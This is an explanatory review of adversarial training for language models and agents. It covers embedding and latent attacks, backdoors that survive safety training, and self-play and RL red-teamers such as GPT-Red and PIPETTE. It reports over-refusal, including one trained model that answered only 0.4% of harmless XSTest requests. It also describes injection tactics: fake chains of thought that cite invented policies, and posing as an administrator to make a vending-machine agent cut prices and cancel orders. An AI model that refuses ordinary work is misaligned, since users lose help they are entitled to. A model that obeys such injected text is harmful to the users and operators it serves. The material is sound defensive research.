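Training on embedding attacks also protected models against text attacks, but unevenly. CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr, but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral, and it made no difference on Phi-3-mini. Over-refusal also persisted. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 multiple-choice questions with the chat template on, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

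Several checks suggest that the robustness is real, though limited. Fine-tuning with the same losses but no attack produced almost no robustness. An embedding attack with no size limit broke every model, so the gradients were not misleading. Training with a single attack step per update also worked, lowering GCG's success rate on Gemma 2B, a small model, by 62.5 percentage points. But image models trained with one-step attacks often appear robust until they are tested with a different attack, and this version was tested only with GCG. The reported correlation between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG is 0.99, but judging by its p-value, it rests on only four models.

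*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why embedding training might protect against added text, using a simplified linear model that learns from examples in its prompt. This model is very different from a real chatbot, so the experiments remain the better evidence.

### Prompts that the training data misses

Models trained in this way may resist an elaborate optimised string but answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Its inner maximisation searches the area around each training prompt, and its outer average includes only the prompts in the dataset. A past-tense request may not be close to any of those prompts, so a better search around the same few hundred won't help.

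Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 for each behaviour that worked best against the model, and ran the embedding attack on the resulting 1,600. They limited the perturbation only through the number of steps, not by capping its size. Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

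They also proved that if the distribution of generated prompts is close enough to that of real prompts, the worst-case loss on the generated prompts is close to the loss on real ones. But nobody knows the real distribution, especially for attackers who are trying to write unusual prompts.

*MixAT* (2025) broadens the training data by combining text attacks with embedding attacks. Its experiments suggest that training on either kind alone limits how well robustness carries over. Training on both takes about as long as CAT or CAPO, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

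### Perturbing hidden activations

The attacker can also change the numbers that pass between later layers, known as activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers f before the attack and the layers g after it, and trained on

min over θ of the average of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

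The only change from ordinary adversarial training is that δ is added to the activations instead of the input. Later layers represent more abstract properties of a text, such as its topic or tone. Many different prompts might lead to the same harmful internal state, and an attack on the activations can produce that state without finding any of them. It can also produce states that no real text would cause, so some of the training may be wasted. To make such states less likely, Casper and colleagues kept the perturbed activations within the range of values seen in the same batch.

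Their attack raised the loss without targeting a particular harmful answer. On ImageNet, latent training improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than pixel-based adversarial training did. For a text classifier, the advantage over embedding-based training was only about 1%. The results depended on which layer they attacked, and they did not test jailbreaks.

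Sheshadri and colleagues did, after giving the attack a target. Their attacker changes the activations at four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, to make a harmful answer more likely. It may change them only at the prompt's token positions, because changes at the answer's positions could dictate the answer directly. They trained Llama 3 8B on this attack combined with embedding attacks. The table compares the result with refusal training, which uses the same toward and away losses without any attack.

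| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful answer already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

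Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against four of the five real attacks. The exception is PAIR, where the adversarial part of the training matters most. Adversarial training took nine times as many passes as refusal training and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

On Llama 2 7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes. It used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, probably because a GPU can process GCG's many candidates in large batches. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 model with a handwritten question about the history of petrol bombs that ended by asking how people make them. All their models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

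### Triggers that training never meets

In a language model, the trigger for a backdoor might be a secret phrase. A developer who doesn't know the phrase can't use it in an attack, and a search over tokens is unlikely to find it. In 2024 work on "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training without the trigger can leave the backdoor in place, and can even teach the model to hide it better. In a few runs by Casper and colleagues, training without the trigger, including latent adversarial training, also made a backdoor more entrenched.

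With a targeted attack, latent training did much better. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models with backdoors, using a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. One model's answers to prompts with the trigger initially scored −12.9. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour safe answers over harmful ones, raised this to −8.7. Adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7, although training never included the trigger. The other four models also improved greatly. But the researchers knew roughly what kind of harm to look for, which a developer facing a real backdoor might not know.

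More recent evidence suggests that backdoors remain hard to remove when the training examples don't contain the trigger. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Safety training removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples when those examples contained the trigger, but without the trigger the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes.

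### Whether larger models are easier to defend

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues describe their work as the first large-scale public study of how the robustness of language models changes with size and computation. To get clear-cut answers, they mostly used language models fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to detect spam. They measured attack success as the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

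Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to fool. In the Pythia family, GCG fooled the smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, on almost every film review, and the model with 12 billion weights on fewer than 20%. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size, and on a task that compared word lengths, size made no difference.

They then trained the models in rounds, each time attacking 200 new texts, adding them to a pool, and training on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round requires more.

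Model size mattered most when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained every model on strings added at the end of the text. When they inserted the string 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably.

For each model size, Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. All the slopes were below 1, so doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, so they think defence could eventually take less computation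 than attack. This extends the trend well beyond the sizes they tested. It also assumes training with GCG, and embedding or latent attacks, which take less computation, might change the slopes.

Canale reanalysed their Pythia data and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the 0.60 power of model size, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining it on the same data would take ten times as much computation, so adversarial training would become a smaller share of the total. But he shows that if the total effort is a sum of several such power laws, measurements on small models underestimate how fast it grows for large ones. He makes no claim about current frontier models.

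A chat model's size is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and resistance within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They did find large differences between families, which they attribute to training data and methods. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about size for seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that in the Qwen2.5 family the benefit of size depends on the type of attack. It also reports that safety declined after two later stages of training, one on preferences and one on tasks with checkable answers, so developers should measure robustness again after each stage.

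The strongest models of 2026 resist most automated jailbreaks but are still vulnerable to repeated attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model's answers. Newer versions were not always more robust than older ones. The study didn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other safeguards, but a fixed set of training prompts covers this kind of adaptive attack worst.

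## Training an attacker against the language model

Token search starts from scratch on each new prompt. A developer can instead train a second language model, a red-teamer, to write the attacks, and it can reuse tricks from one task on the next. Training the red-teamer requires only the outcome of each attempt, so the method also works against agents, where gradients cannot pass through tool calls. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using such attackers to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

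The red-teamer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several attacks for the same task, the developer runs each one against the target, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the common version that He and colleagues describe, each attack's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attacks succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attacks score 1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the red-teamer learns nothing from the task. Training therefore does little to push a red-teamer that has one reliable attack to find others.

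The developer can freeze the defender while the attacker learns, then train the defender on the attacks that succeeded. Or both can learn at once, which researchers call self-play. A fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness as the frozen perturbation in the one-weight game, because the defender can get better at resisting those attacks while staying vulnerable to other attacks.

OpenAI reports that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader can recognise every successful prompt injection, because attackers have different goals. For example, one may want an agent to leak a file, while another may want it to answer in a different language.

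### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 that uses the same model as attacker and defender. Each game starts with a plain request, harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it writes.

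A judge model decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains one reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount if it makes the wrong choice. The attacker's total is the defender's with the opposite sign. If the first reward is 1 and the second is 0.5, the defender's totals are as follows.

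| Defender's answer | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answer without a refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original intent, so it can't turn every harmless request into a harmful one. Both roles earn a reward for following the required format.

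Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at any Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the simplified game, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a bare refusal earns exactly 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sends that prompt would limit the defender's payoff to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must already limit it to −1 or lower. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

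The proof requires refusal to be a safe fallback on every prompt. This holds in the table because the lowest reward for refusing (0.5) is above the highest reward for a harmful answer (−0.5). If the second reward were 1.5, refusing a request that the judge classifies as harmless would earn −0.5, and a harmful answer to it would earn 0.5. The argument would then fail for a well-disguised jailbreak, which a judge may classify as harmless.

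Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. "Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the judge. The theorem explains why both sides should keep learning, but experiments are needed to measure how much the game helps in practice.

The main experiment compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions of Qwen2.5 14B in the table also trained on ordinary conversations. The first four rows give attack success rates, so lower is better.

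| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised harmful requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

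Self-play protected the model better than training on fixed attacks did on three of the four attack tests, though the model answered slightly fewer of the harmless XSTest requests. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training, so that result probably overstates the method's benefit. Self-play without the ordinary conversations lowered attack success on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in general conversation fell to 21.0%.

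Attacks that adapt to the model still worked fairly often. PAIR's success rate on the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, in which a team of language models plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game had a single turn, which may be why training helped less against X-Teaming.

Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, even though it started from many different requests. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it is more likely with a frozen defender because a tactic that works once keeps working. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

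Self-play requires a manageable amount of compute for models of this size. It took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, and most runs finished in two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the model and the method. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.4% of harmless requests made to look suspicious before training, 93.6% after training with the private reasoning, and only 52.8% after training without it. Liu and colleagues also tested the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues on the same model. This method stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported only a small loss on MMLU, which doesn't test for over-refusal.

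### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale, mainly to prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a red-teamer that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. They trained it with roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. Each round of the game works as follows:

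1. Choose a task, a defender model, and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
2. Give the red-teamer a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server, and let it test drafts on the defender.
3. Discard the test runs and check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with the user's task.
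5. Reward the red-teamer if the attack reached its goal, reward the defender if it resisted and finished the task, and update both.

The testing in step 2 lets the red-teamer see why one attempt failed before writing the next, as a human attacker does. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over many queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

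In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues switched to many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to find each one's weakness. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each attack that beat one model on the other eight, it didn't always work. Attackers trained against defenders that were never updated did worse against unfamiliar models and were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

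One of the more effective attacks GPT-Red found is the fake chain of thought. GPT-Red writes a search result that resembles the agent's private reasoning, cites an invented policy, and ends with a decision to run the attacker's command. The agent then treats the text as its own earlier reasoning. These attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler ones, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, had stopped working.

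GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Part of the difference comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

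GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It posed as a trusted administrator to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The results range from almost perfect to mediocre, largely because some test attacks resemble the training attacks more closely than others.

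| Test attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded | Same attacker |
| Fake chains of thought | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% on GPT-5.1 | From an attacker trained to specialise in them |
| GPT-Red in a copy of the public contest | Under 4% succeeded | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% | Same attacker, but stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks |
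| Human attacks from the contest | None succeeded | Human attackers, but fixed attacks |

A direct injection is text in the chat that tries to override the developer's instructions. The 0.05% failure rate, or one in 2,000, shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist direct injections from the model that helped train it, but it is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle a different attacker. The human attacks come from a different source, but nobody revised them after seeing GPT-5.6's answers.

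The held-out tests are more demanding. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each area, such as web search, out of training, along with all of agentic coding. Robustness rose on all of these tests during training, so what the model learned carried over to attacks it hadn't trained on. But almost half the attacks in the hardest test still succeeded. Some of those apparent successes may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that label noise can keep any model from a perfect score.

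OpenAI reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks, so the results provide the least evidence about those.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. The update repeats the success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks but gives higher rates for attacks that reach agents through tools and outside content. In the system card for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, after new rounds with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests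 better while refusing fewer harmless ones. The improvement can't be credited to self-play alone, because the new model differs in other ways.

### Why a more successful attacker can be a worse teacher

In the study that introduced PIPETTE, He et al. tested whether the red-teamer that breaks the most tasks is the best one to train against, which seems likely because it gives the defender more to learn from. They ran two existing red-teamers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks, each against a frozen agent. They then trained agents on the successful injections, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation, in which the agent copies the actions it took when there was no attack.

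They tested the agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, with three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections. In the other two, a language model kept revising its injection for about 250 attempts per task. The last three columns of the table give the highest success rate among the three attacks, first for agents trained on injections from each older red-teamer, then for agents trained on injections from PIPETTE's red-teamer.

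| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer broke only 33.39%, but with reinforcement learning, PISmith's injections produced a weaker defender than RL-Hammer's. PISmith's injections also produced the weaker defender in both Llama comparisons, and so in three of the four settings overall.

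With 40 test tasks, however, each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. Two of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are a single task, and a third is two tasks. Only the first row shows a large difference, 19 tasks against 11, and even that is slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The experiment shows that a high success rate in red-teaming doesn't guarantee a robust defender, but it's only weak evidence that a high rate does harm. PIPETTE's red-teamer broke the most training tasks, 70.54% on Qwen3 4B, and produced the most robust agent in every row.

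He et al. think the explanation is mode collapse. Both older methods try to prevent it by rewarding differences in wording, but RL-Hammer's attacker can earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text before the same attack. PISmith reduces its reward for varied wording once attacks start to succeed. A defender trained on thousands of rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist little else.

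### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE measures the variety of injections by how they work. A language model first describes how each successful injection diverted the agent. For example, the attacker may claim that the user's task is complete and a new one has begun, or list the malicious request as an item on a to-do list. An algorithm turns the descriptions into vectors and searches for a small set of basic strategies, called the strategy dictionary, that can be combined to reproduce those vectors.

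For each new injection, a second language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the strategies in the dictionary explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rating becomes the explainability score, and the red-teamer earns a coverage reward of

success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack with a rating of 5 earns no coverage reward, one with a rating of 4 earns 0.25, and one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. Strange text that fails to divert the agent earns nothing. The method rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies in it, so the red-teamer can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

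He and colleagues also used the dictionary method to test for mode collapse. They built a dictionary from each red-teamer's attacks and checked how well it explained an unfamiliar set of injections. On Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports their explanation, but nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgement. The three red-teamers also produced different numbers of attacks, and He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the difference in robustness.

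PIPETTE keeps its target frozen during red-teaming, as the older methods do. To discourage the attacker from repeating attacks, Self-RedTeam lets the defender learn, GPT-Red adds defenders, and PIPETTE changes the reward. No experiment has compared the three directly, but a developer could combine them.

### Losing the ability to do ordinary tasks

An agent that does less is harder to attack, so a low attack success rate can hide a loss of usefulness. He and colleagues also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

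| Source of training attacks | Training method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| PISmith | Imitation | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE | Reinforcement learning | 59.79% | 35.05% |
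| PIPETTE | PIPETTE's own method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Imitation gave the lowest attack success rates in the previous table, but it hurt performance on ordinary tasks the most. In the worst case, Llama completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. Imitation shows an agent a correct sequence of actions but doesn't teach it how to recover if its first step is different. The agent may also learn to treat any text phrased as a command as suspicious, even when the text is harmless.

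Reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own actions, but the standard reward is a single score for the whole task. An agent that ignores an injection but then stops too early gets zero, the same as one that carries out the injection, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

PIPETTE's training adds two remedies. The agent first learns to check in its reasoning whether new data contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training then scores each token the agent writes by comparing its probability under two prompts, one that warns the agent to ignore the injection and one that tells the agent to obey it. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the warning and 0.2 under the order to obey scores ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, before an adjustment for the batch average. If the probabilities are swapped, it scores −1.1. An early step towards the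 attacker's goal therefore gets a low score of its own, even if the rest of the task goes well.

With these additions, both agents completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than before training. Qwen3 4B gained only three tasks out of 97, so it is safer to conclude only that the method did not reduce performance.

He and colleagues then tested the full method on three models against the two attacks that revise their injections, TAP and a genetic search.

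| Agent | TAP, before | TAP, after | Genetic search, before | Genetic search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The final attack success rates, between 0% and 10%, are much lower than before, but they come from the same 40 tasks. Even with no successes in 40, the true rate could be as high as 7%. The attacks used a small model with 4 billion weights, and a stronger model with more attempts might succeed more often. Qwen3.6 27B also became less useful under attack. Before training, it completed the user's task in 97.5% of attacked runs. After training, it did so in 87.5% of runs under TAP and 90.0% under the genetic search.

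### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

PIPETTE runs one round of red-teaming and then one round of training, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. Repeating the cycle should help, and the board game Go is a good setting for testing this because the rules limit what an attacker can do, success is easy to measure, and a program can't protect itself by refusing to play.

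KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. But in earlier work, researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Even amateurs could beat this attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) asked whether adversarial training could remove KataGo's weakness.

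KataGo and the attacker took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. Given enough time to search for its moves, each version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. It also kept its defences against earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds.

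The attacker from the last round still won 42% of games against the final KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 possible continuations for each move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 continuations per move, although it was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so adversarial training had made KataGo harder to exploit when it examined more continuations.

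Most of these attacks were variations on the same ring. A human who understands one of them can defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Replacing its convolutional network with a transformer didn't help, since a version of the attack still won 78% of games. KataGo's developer had also tried adding positions with rings to the program's normal training. That program never lost to the original attacker, but a new attacker won 91% of games at 512 continuations by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

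Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways to produce varied attacks would help most. Language agents face a much wider range of attacks than a Go program does, so a few rounds of training are unlikely to cover them all.

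### Planning the next round

A red-teamer trained against last month's model has mostly learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. The developer should train a new one against the current model, while keeping earlier attacks in the defender's training data, as the Go experiment did. Training a new red-teamer becomes difficult once the defender is strong. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and provide no training signal. Starting from a more capable model, or letting the red-teamer test drafts as GPT-Red does, makes successes common enough to learn from.

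Developers should track how varied a red-teamer's successful attacks are, as well as how many it finds. Suppose it finds 1,000, of which 850 use one strategy and 50 use each of three others. One way to measure variety is to take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. This gives the number of equally common strategies that would be just as varied, which here is about 1.8, compared with 4 if the attacks were evenly split. If the number of attacks keeps growing but this figure doesn't, the developer should change the reward or add defenders before collecting more attacks.

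**The developer should hold out whole families of attack for testing**, because a random split puts rewordings of the same trick in both the training and test sets. If the defender trains on fake chains of thought, the test should include strategies that never appeared in training, such as false claims that the task is finished. It should also include types of task that were held out of training, as GPT-5.6's test on agentic coding did, and at least one attack that adapts to the finished model. The test also needs enough tasks to detect a difference. A drop in attack success from 5% to 3% equals two standard errors when each model faces about 770 attacked tasks.

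The developer should include harmless tasks in both training and testing. Some should contain text that looks like an attack but isn't, such as an email that asks for a reply by Friday. For a chat model, the equivalent is a harmless question about a dangerous-sounding subject. When a task does contain an attack, the developer should record whether the agent finished the user's work as well as whether it resisted the attack.

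A round of training should prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day, and attackers tamper with 100 of them. A round that lowers attack success from 5% to 3% prevents two successful attacks a day. If it also lowers the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 0.1 percentage points, about 1,000 more tasks fail each day. The round is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 500 times as much harm as a failed task, which may be true for an agent with access to bank accounts but not for one that sorts newsletters.

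The developer can also track how much compute a new attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate on the held-out tasks, starting from the same model each time. If that amount rises sharply after a round of training, another round is probably worthwhile. If it hardly changes, the defender is learning individual attacks, as KataGo did, and it would be better to train on more varied attacks or limit what the agent can do without approval.
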